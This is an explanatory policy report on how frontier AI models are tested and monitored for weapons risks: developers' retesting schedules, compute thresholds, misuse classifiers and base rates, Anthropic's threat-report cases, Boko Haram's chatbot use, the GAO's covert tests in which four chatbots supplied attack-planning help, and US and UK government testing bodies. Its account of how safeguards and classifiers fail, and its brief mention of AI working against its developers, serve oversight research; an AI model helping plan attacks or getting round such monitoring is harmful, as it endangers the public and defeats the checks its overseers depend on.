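Anthropic sets the clearest schedule. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, the company promises, "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months". A Risk Report covers the threats Anthropic considered, the test results and safeguards for each model, and whether the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis whenever it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed.

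The deadline applies to the report, and Anthropic decides which tests to rerun for it. Models that stay inside the company are also only partly covered. Anthropic promises an analysis within 30 days if it finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than the models it has already analysed, but only for risks from AI that works against its developers' intentions or AI that automates research. An internal model that became much better at helping people make biological weapons would not trigger the clause for that reason alone.

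The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, sets no testing interval. Its testing rules apply to "any new or updated deployment" that could plausibly reach a threshold for which OpenAI has not already documented adequate safeguards. Examples include every frontier model planned for outside release, any AI agent that substantially advances the frontier (even if only employees use it), and an existing model whose weights OpenAI decides to publish. Minor updates and distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one, count only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

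OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under the framework, the company decides every six months whether to update its report on each of its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it updates a model or suspects that the risk has changed.

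These exceptions are sensible, since nobody gains from a full assessment of a model about to be replaced. But OpenAI can't know that a model's capabilities are unchanged, or that an update has unexpectedly increased them, unless it has already done some testing. The clauses work only if the company routinely runs quick tests, which the framework permits "from time to time" but doesn't require.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, according to Constantin. Two weeks later it still used the framework's thresholds to classify Astra. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a further rule, under which a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before outsiders use it. The first review closes some of the gap that the Hugging Face incident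 exposed, because it comes before employees rely on the model for practical work.

In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind planned to set alert thresholds low enough to give a warning before a model reached a dangerous level and before the next round of tests. It also said it might test more often or lower the thresholds if progress became too fast for the margin between the alert threshold and the dangerous level.

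### How much can change between two tests?

If a capability doubles every D months, then over the T months between two tests it grows by this factor:

growth = 2^(T/D)

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length would grow by a factor of about 2.4 in six months and about 5.9 in a year.

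Suppose a developer sets a threshold at cyber tasks that take an expert 20 hours, roughly the length of AISI's Last Ones range. If the developer waits for a result of 20 hours, models may have been over the threshold for months. To be warned in time, it has to act on a lower result:

alarm level = threshold / 2^(T/D)

The table gives the alarm level for AISI's estimate and for a faster doubling time of three months.

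| Time between tests | Growth if D = 4.7 months | Alarm level | Growth if D = 3 months | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 12.9 hours | 2 times | 10 hours |
| 6 months | 2.4 times | 8.3 hours | 4 times | 5 hours |
| 12 months | 5.9 times | 3.4 hours | 16 times | 1.25 hours |

The developer also needs time to respond, so if new safeguards take three months to build, it should add three months to T. With tests every six months and AISI's doubling time, this lowers the alarm level from 8.3 hours to about 5.3 hours.

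The same formula shows when the next test is due:

T = D × log₂(threshold / latest result)

A model at 10 hours is one doubling below the threshold, so the developer has 4.7 months. At 15 hours, the developer has less than two months. A fixed interval of six months is therefore reasonable for a model far below a threshold but much too long for one close to it.

If progress is faster than assumed, all these margins are too small. AISI reported in May 2026 that later models had exceeded its February trend, so the table includes a shorter doubling time of three months as an illustration. A developer that tests once a year and assumes a doubling time of 4.7 months would set its alarm at 3.4 hours. If the doubling time were three months, it would need to set the alarm at 1.25 hours.

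The formula describes the best model available at any time, as new models replace old ones. A single model with fixed weights improves only through better scaffolding, tools and prompts, and those gains may follow a slower curve or no curve at all. Progress also comes in steps. On AISI's hardened range, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. A margin based on average growth can be too small just before such a step.

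A doubling time also requires a quantity that can keep doubling, such as hours, rather than a score of 60 per cent on a biology exam. Trials with people don't give a reliable trend either, because their success rates are only a few per cent, with wide margins of error. Developers therefore have to choose a margin for biological weapons largely by judgement. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model under its existing protections if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. In version 3.4, Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

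### Compute thresholds

Some laws use the amount of computation in training to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which brings additional legal duties. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26, and California's law on frontier AI uses the same figure. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach the European threshold in less than 12 days and the American one in about 116 days.

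These thresholds are easy to administer. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins. Training on this scale needs large data centres and specialised chips, which officials can trace through sales and export licences. The scaling research that Whittlestone and Clark cited also gave the figure some scientific support.

Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, argue in *The LLM Mirage* (2026) that officials have confused what they can measure with what they want to prevent. They note that Executive Order 14110 cited chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks but identified models by their size and training. They give several examples of weapons-relevant AI that a compute threshold would miss, including two that need far fewer than 10^25 operations. Ukraine's forces use models with millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than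 the smallest large language models, on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is used to train a system that recognises radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

Gupta and Reddie also argue that compute rules are politically fragile. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a framework that extended export controls from chips to the weights of advanced models. Within four months it announced it would withdraw the framework, citing the burden on industry and harm to diplomacy. In December the government allowed exports of H200-class chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. They argue that officials never had to show that the weapons risk had fallen, because nobody had defined that risk in testable terms.

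Gupta and Reddie would instead define weaponisation by intent and demonstrated ability, and test for it continuously. Evaluators independent of industry would maintain tests for chemical and biological design, cyberattacks and military targeting, using different combinations of data, algorithms and chips. If the tests showed that a dangerous task had become possible on modest hardware, the export rules would change immediately. This monitoring would be far broader than any developer's framework. Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that it could create a bottleneck at the testing centre and that companies could tailor their models to the tests.

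The Ukrainian and Chinese examples are convincing evidence that compute is a poor guide to the risks of AI built into weapons. They are weaker evidence about the misuse of general-purpose models, which the EU threshold mainly addresses. On AISI's ranges, the newest frontier models carried out attacks that their predecessors could not. Gupta and Reddie also cite Chinese companies that trained leading models on chips that complied with export limits. This counts against limits on chips more than against a training threshold, because a company with enough slower chips can still exceed 10^25 operations.

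Defenders of compute thresholds answer that the thresholds work as a first filter. A regulator can't examine every model, but it can use compute to decide in advance, with little effort, where to look first. Testing then shows how dangerous a model is. If the filter catches a harmless model, the result is an unnecessary assessment. This defence fits Gupta and Reddie's position better than their title suggests. They don't claim that compute is irrelevant, and they would keep thresholds as long as test results determined where to set them.

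But a small model built specially for biology, or one distilled from a frontier model, could be dangerous yet fall below the compute limit and never be tested. So compute is a reasonable way to choose which general-purpose models to test, but falling below the limit is weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Which weapons do the frameworks cover?

A trigger leads to a useful test only if the framework covers the weapon in question. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help that lets them create known threats, and its "Critical" threshold if, for example, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. Anthropic has similar thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons, but its table of thresholds has no separate entry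 for cyberattacks or nuclear weapons.

Both companies compare a model's help with what was available at a fixed point in the past. For its High threshold, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and for novel weapons Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If they compared each new model only with the previous one, small improvements could add up to a great deal of help without any single model seeming to add much.

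Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined which tests OpenAI had committed to. They sorted the framework's provisions by whether they allow, request or demand an action, where a demand is something nobody can work around. They found that the framework requests tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks, but only research for nuclear and radiological weapons. It does not request tests of whether models could help develop lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives. It demands no tests, because OpenAI's chief executive controls the resources for them and can decide without the company's Safety Advisory Group.

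The finding that nothing is demanded follows partly from the definition, because almost any voluntary company policy would fail a standard that allows no loopholes. The list of weapons is more informative, though it may also be generous to OpenAI. OpenAI says in a footnote that it will prioritize biological tests and use them as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category, so a model could pass without a thorough test of its chemical capabilities.

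OpenAI says it leaves nuclear weapons out because the essential information is classified, fissile material is hard to obtain, and nobody can study the subject fully outside a classified setting. These are good reasons for governments to do the testing, but they don't show that the risk is low. The Frontier Governance Framework repeats the argument, although it includes all CBRN weapons among the risks it addresses. It also uses a much lower threshold for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework does. The Frontier Governance Framework sets it at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, and the Preparedness Framework at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

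A broader comparison came from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54 per cent.

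Scores were especially low for defining how much risk a company will accept, and no company reached 25 per cent. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how they would measure them. This is a problem for retesting because nobody can calculate a safety margin below a threshold without a number. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for risks they had not already listed. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

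Stelling and colleagues based these grades on what companies had written, and a company may test more or less thoroughly than it promises. They acknowledge that their scores involve judgement and that a young field will do badly against industries with decades of practice. Anthropic's grade predates the complete rewrite of its policy in February 2026, so it doesn't apply to version 3.4. The figure of 54 per cent is probably the most useful, because it rests on commitments that at least one competitor had already made.

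### When a test reaches its ceiling

Repeating a test is useful only while models can still do better or worse on it. A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the top that it no longer distinguishes between them. After that, even a much more capable model gets about the same score as the last one.

METR's measurements have reached such a limit. METR gives models tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person takes, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. It can estimate this well only if it has enough tasks that are too long for the model. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours".

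That result is a lower bound, and the true value could be 20 hours or 60. Going from 16 hours to 64 would take two doublings, or more than nine months of progress at 4.7 months per doubling. A developer with a threshold at 40 hours could not tell from METR's figure whether it still had time to prepare.

The obvious remedy is a harder test, but harder tests take longer to build. To establish that a task takes 40 hours, at least one skilled person, and preferably several, must spend about 40 hours on it. The new test may also soon become too easy. Two models had already beaten AISI's hardened cyber range when AISI published the results. A new test also interrupts the series because its scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Evaluators can link the two sets of scores by running several older models on both tests, if those models are still available.

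Saturating a test does not prove a model is dangerous, any more than a high score on a biology exam does. When a model passes OpenAI's quick tests, the company also considers expert red-teaming and expensive outside studies. If doubt remains, it may treat the model as over the threshold, as it has done before.

This caution protects against a wrong guess about the present threshold, but the developer still has to know how close the model is to the next one. Anthropic's higher threshold concerns whether a well-funded team could develop a novel weapon without a specialist it would otherwise need, one of a few hundred or so. A saturated exam on known laboratory methods is little help in judging that, so the developer has to build a separate test before models become good enough to pass it.

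## What can be monitored after a model is released?

Tests before release can only estimate what people might do with a model. With a hosted model, one that runs on servers the developer controls, the developer can also see what people actually ask for. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all monitor accounts for suspicious behaviour, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. Developers cannot monitor an open-weight model this way when it runs on somebody else's computer.

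### How a developer watches a hosted model

Most monitoring starts with a classifier, a program that scores requests and answers for signs of prohibited use. If the score is high enough, the system can block the answer or pass the request to a less capable model. Anthropic's Fable model, for example, passes most biology and chemistry requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. If a flag is worrying, a human investigator may also read the account's conversations together and try to identify the user. The company can then ban the account and tell other developers or the authorities.

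Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 that went through all these steps. A classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have made the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Similar work could also help develop vaccines. The application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator returned within days.

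AI agents are harder to monitor because they take many steps, each of which may look harmless. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* recommends monitoring how the agent's plan changes instead of single answers. Organisations would log the original goal, every change of plan, the tools the agent used, its requests for more access, and what people approved or refused. A supervisor could then stop an agent that drifts from permitted research towards restricted work.

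### Why most flagged users are innocent

Even a very accurate classifier mostly flags innocent people if malicious users are rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer checks a million biology conversations, ten of them malicious, with a classifier that flags 99 per cent of the malicious conversations and clears 99 per cent of the innocent ones. It would flag about ten malicious conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones.

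| Invented example | Malicious | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | about 10 | about 10,000 |
| Cleared | close to 0 | about 990,000 |

The chance that a flagged conversation is malicious is therefore:

9.9 / (9.9 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.001

Only about one flag in a thousand is correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than about one innocent conversation in 100,000. Overall accuracy is misleading here, because a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.999 per cent of the time.

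If an investigator needed 15 minutes for each flag, checking all of them would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Looking at whole accounts would help. If errors were random, an innocent user with 20 conversations would have only about a one in a thousand chance of collecting three or more false flags. But a virologist who studies dangerous viruses may set off the same classifier every day, so repeated flags distinguish malicious users from the general public better than from specialists.

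A company should have stronger evidence before it takes more serious action against a user. Wrongly blocking an answer may delay a researcher by a few minutes, but a ban can interrupt a project and a police investigation can end a career. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", which leaves much to the company's judgement. Reporting a user to the authorities is also less useful when a state sponsors the research, because the local authorities may already know about it and approve.

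### Trusted access

Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work. It now considers trusted access programmes "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities". In these programmes, a company checks users' identities and legitimacy before giving them capabilities that the public doesn't get. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have trusted access programmes too. According to The Irish Times, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI companies could build on the protocols that pharmaceutical companies already have for handling dangerous biological material.

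Vetting is most useful for the specialists whom classifiers handle worst, but a respectable employer doesn't prove that their work is harmless. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so they could have answered questions about their work honestly without revealing its purpose. Vetting by institution may also shut out small laboratories and independent researchers, who have fewer credentials to show.

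### What Anthropic found

Some companies publish threat reports on misuse they have detected on their own services. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in biology and six involving conventional weapons. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no company had previously published evidence of potential misuse of its own platform for biological weapons development. OpenAI and Google had drawn attention to other abuse, such as illicit distillation, in which a company secretly trains its model on answers from a competitor's model. Google published a threat tracker on the practice in 2026.

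The biology cases differed a great deal in how much help the researchers got.

| Research | What Claude did |
|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus more transmissible | The classifier blocked the grant request, but Claude later helped edit research outputs |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Classifiers confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help over several weeks |
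| Immune evasion in orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| Venom toxins, mainly for new medicines | Claude helped build a catalogue and a system for designing new molecules, largely without being blocked |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Claude helped with the research and progress reports, largely without being blocked |

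Anthropic said the people involved were working scientists and that it was not claiming they intended harm. It did not name the institutions, countries, agents or techniques. These omissions protect the scientists and keep dangerous details private, but they also prevent outsiders from checking Anthropic's interpretation.

Anthropic closed these scientists' accounts, which doesn't necessarily stop research, although news reports said it had stopped the scientists. The chikungunya work continued after the first bans. In both toxin cases, the company banned the accounts for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude. Its biology classifier had let most of the toxin work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from getting information about known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

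Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not regard the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat, and the published details support that judgement. The cases are better evidence that scientists in state-supported programmes want American models enough to get around access restrictions.

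The six conventional weapons cases came from China, Russia and Yemen. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, because within hours the group asked Claude why. A small team of Russian freelancers worked on a drone swarm whose software could choose targets, including people, and order a detonation without a human decision. They tested parts of it on real electronics. A general-purpose model can therefore help people build autonomous weapons.

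Investigators used to learn about such programmes largely from recovered hardware and public sources. A developer may see the work while people are still designing the weapon, but only the parts they use its model for. Banning an account can come too late, as it did with the Yemeni group, which had already built simulation tools that worked offline, without Claude.

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. This count doesn't measure how common such misuse is, because it includes only the accounts that Anthropic caught. If the count doubled next year, the cause could be more attackers or better detection. Outsiders could use these counts to follow a trend only if companies also published how many accounts they examined and what methods they used.

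### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

Interviews can uncover misuse that companies miss or don't publish. In July 2026 the University of Cambridge released a study by terrorism researcher Antonia Juelich, based on 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members said both of the group's main factions had used chatbots to plan attacks, work on explosives, troubleshoot weapons and review operations afterwards. The tools included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

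Former members also said that foreign operatives trained selected faction commanders, and that specialist units managed the accounts and paid subscriptions. They said ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools and had to pass their questions to a commander or one of these units. A few accounts may therefore have carried questions from many people. If so, an investigator would have more to find in each account, but counting accounts would understate how many people benefited.

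The evidence comes mainly from the memories of former members of the group. Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* notes that the study contains no platform records or forensic evidence, and that several claims could not be independently confirmed. Juelich records that former members believed AI made the group more effective, but she does not claim to have measured whether it did. She also did not test whether the group could get the same help from models with the latest safeguards. Some former members were open to weapons that cause mass casualties, but the uses they described were conventional.

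Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, said the interviews supported his own research. According to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, he expects AI to improve what such groups already do more than to give them new kinds of attack. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* also predicts a cumulative effect. This is a reason to monitor requests about conventional attacks as well as the rare ones about biological weapons.

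Monitoring by AI companies may matter more if terrorists need fewer human helpers. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, argues that future AI could make plotters harder to detect by reducing their need to contact others for support. Police often depend on informants and intercepted messages. If a plotter consults only a chatbot, the company hosting it may be the only one that could notice the plot.

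### The GAO test

According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had each supplied information for attack plans in covert tests. The GAO judged the plans largely viable.

The companies replied that they had strengthened their safeguards since the spring tests. OpenAI said its newer GPT-6 Astra model generally refused more often or gave safer alternatives when it was given the requests behind 325 of the responses. GAO's report contains no independent verification of this, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said the company also relies on "monitoring, human review and enforcement", according to Tom's Guide's *US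 senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026).

Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had given any advantage over an ordinary web search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the investigation's scope, so the test did not measure uplift. The investigators also assembled the plans themselves, using outside sources and their own experience, so the quality of a plan doesn't show how much the chatbot contributed. GAO accepted that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that it could not rank the four chatbots from its results.

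GAO's test tells us more about whether safeguards hold against determined users than about monitoring, but it gives a few hints about the latter. One company suspended an investigator's account after the testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, but GAO couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. A late suspension can't take back information the user already has, but the company could still help police by reporting the user in time. GAO did not establish whether any of the companies would have made such a report.

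In a separate note, GAO wrote that developers' incentives mostly favour improving performance over addressing security problems such as malicious use. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the covert tests, wants stronger safeguards before release and wants illegal activity reported to the police. The law already requires developers to report some incidents, but these reports serve a different purpose from a tip about one dangerous customer.

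### Privacy and research freedom

Scientists give chatbots unpublished ideas, grant applications and progress reports, and monitoring exposes these to a company's staff and software. Anthropic notes that researchers inadvertently disclose secrets to its models, and it considers this information valuable for defence. A scientist with a promising drug candidate may decide to use another tool for this reason. Anthropic's 30-day search also selected activity by its links to institutions, so it examined researchers because of where they worked, even though most were doing ordinary science.

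Excessive suspicion can also make monitoring less effective. Homeland Security News Wire warns that treating ordinary biomedical questions as suspicious would hinder legitimate research and push some of it into less accountable channels. If a hosted model keeps blocking a researcher's questions, the researcher can switch to an open-weight model, where no developer will see any later warning signs.

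Homeland Security News Wire proposes clear rules, procedural safeguards, limited data retention and strict controls on who may see the data. It also proposes treating ordinary research differently from an agent's attempt to take a consequential action in the outside world. These limits would still let a company investigate serious cases.

The hardest conflict is over how long to keep conversations. Some customers use services that store none, and Anthropic found that it couldn't see some of the activity it was investigating because of this. It argues that companies need to keep some data to detect misuse. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, so a company that deleted everything after a day could easily have missed the pattern. One compromise would be to delete unflagged conversations quickly, keep flagged ones longer, and record each time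 an employee opens one. People who lose access should also be able to appeal to someone who wasn't involved in the original decision, since most flags are likely to be wrong.

### What nobody can watch

None of this monitoring covers copies of an open-weight model. Users can also fine-tune these copies, which means training them further on data of their choice. Fine-tuning may weaken the model's trained refusals or make it better at a specialised task, and the developer's tests of the original version won't reveal either change.

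People also combine models they run themselves with hosted ones. A Chinese researcher whom Anthropic linked to military institutions used Claude to build software for jamming radar and choosing air-defence targets, and connected the software to a model on an internal network. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so banning his account stopped further help from Claude but left the system running.

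Biological design tools are another gap in monitoring. These models are trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict the properties of molecules or propose new ones. Many are free to download. A user may enter a sequence and get another back without stating a purpose in conversation, so a classifier built for chatbots would have little text to analyze. The researcher in Anthropic's venom case used Claude to help build a tool of this kind. If such a tool runs elsewhere, Anthropic can see how Claude helped build it but not necessarily what it later produces.

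The latest estimates put open-weight models about four months behind closed ones overall, and two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The AI Security Institute estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model with a four-month lead can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long, and one with a seven-month lead about 2.8 times as long. If the best closed model could complete tasks that take an expert 20 hours, an open model could complete tasks of about 11 hours with the shorter lag and 7 hours with the longer one.

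Defenders can use the lag to prepare. Claude Mythos Preview completed the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network in April 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, open models would reach that level between August and November. Companies can fix many software weaknesses in that time if they start when the closed model shows the ability. Developing a vaccine or replacing old industrial equipment usually takes longer, so governments have to start before tests show a dangerous ability.

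These dates are rough, because a model can be four months behind on a general benchmark and much further behind on a particular weapons task. Large open models also need expensive hardware, which limits who can run them. But distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, could shorten the lag. Anthropic says that since February 2026 it has detected further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories to copy abilities from Claude. In its own research, models trained on a frontier model's answers could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when few of the answers concerned those subjects, and they did not inherit the frontier model's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude, but if its finding is right, blocking weapons-related answers will not be enough to keep dangerous abilities out of open models.

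## Who tests models for governments, and with what powers?

In the United States and Britain, government specialists test frontier models before release, but only if the developer agrees. The European Union's AI Office has had a legal power to demand access since August 2026. Governments run their own tests partly because they hold classified knowledge about weapons. When Britain founded its testing body in 2023, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security". OpenAI gives much the same reason for leaving nuclear weapons out of its Preparedness Framework.

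### The US testing centre and the TRAINS task force

The American testing centre is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and on 29 September he ordered federal agencies to use it in official communications, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

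The centre is too small to employ specialists in every kind of weapon. In November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force, which it chairs, to work with agencies that have them. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members:

- the Department of Defense, including its AI office and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems
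- the Department of Energy, with ten national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, whose Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend civilian government networks
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency

By May 2026 the task force had participants from more than ten agencies. They design tests together, assess risks and take part in red-teaming. Their remit includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, a wider range of weapons than any developer's framework covers. The Energy Department is especially useful because its laboratories design the country's nuclear warheads. Their staff can judge answers that no company employee could legally check.

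### What developers give the centre

The centre gets its access through voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first in August 2024, and the centre later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, bringing the total to five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Meta, which also develops frontier models, was not among them.

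Under these agreements, a developer gives the centre a model before the public can use it, often with the safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and the tests can take place in classified facilities. The centre shares its findings with the developer, which decides whether to change anything. The centre can test the model again after release, when the safeguards are on.

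NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The number shows that the arrangement works in practice, but it is hard to interpret without knowing which models the centre tested, for which weapons, and what it found. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website describing the three new agreements and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

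### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that created another route for government testing, this time led by security agencies. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge. NIST is only one of the bodies they have to consult. They had 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

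1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark that measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.
2. They set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the definition.
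4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals.

A covered frontier model in the United States is thus one that scores above a secret threshold on a secret test. Developers have to ask whether their model is covered, whereas they can calculate for themselves whether they have used 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

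The order sets a maximum window of 30 days, with no minimum. The window ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, though news reports often describe it as 30 days before release. A month is enough for repeated attempts on a cyber range, since GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's hardened network took less than two days. It would be too short for a trial with human participants, such as the one at Active Site, where the laboratory work alone took eight weeks.

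The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a developer can decline the whole process without violating it. But companies deciding whether to cooperate will know that the government has other powers. In June, it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to two of its models.

The benchmark concerns only cyberattacks, so a model that gave exceptional help with biological weapons but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The government could examine it only under CAISI's agreements, which also allow tests in biology and chemistry. This gap may be small for general-purpose models, because the strongest ones tend to do well in both fields. It is larger for specialised biological design tools, because most of their developers are not among the five companies with agreements.

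The Congressional Research Service sees further gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition is too narrow or the review is too short. It also warns that collecting detailed information about many companies' models in federal systems could attract attackers. The order provided no new funding.

### The confidential framework

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House completed the framework by its deadline at the start of August. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even confirm that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that his company had submitted its Astra model, and he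 called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework.

There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. Published questions can end up in training data, which would spoil the benchmark, and a list of the attacks that most worry the NSA would help attackers. But the administration could publish the rules of the process without revealing any of the test. Those rules include how long a review lasts, what the government may do with a model while it has it, and which companies take part.

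### How the UK's AI Security Institute compares

AISI, a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models under voluntary agreements, as CAISSI does. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model.

| | CAISSI (United States) | AISI (United Kingdom) |
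|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years | About £66 million a year, plus an extra £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| Staff | Less than a third as many as AISI | More than 100 technical staff |
| Access | Before and after release, under agreements with five developers | Before release, under agreements with major developers |
| Publication | Stopped publishing its model assessments in June 2026 | Publishes results for selected models |
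| Power to compel access | None | None |

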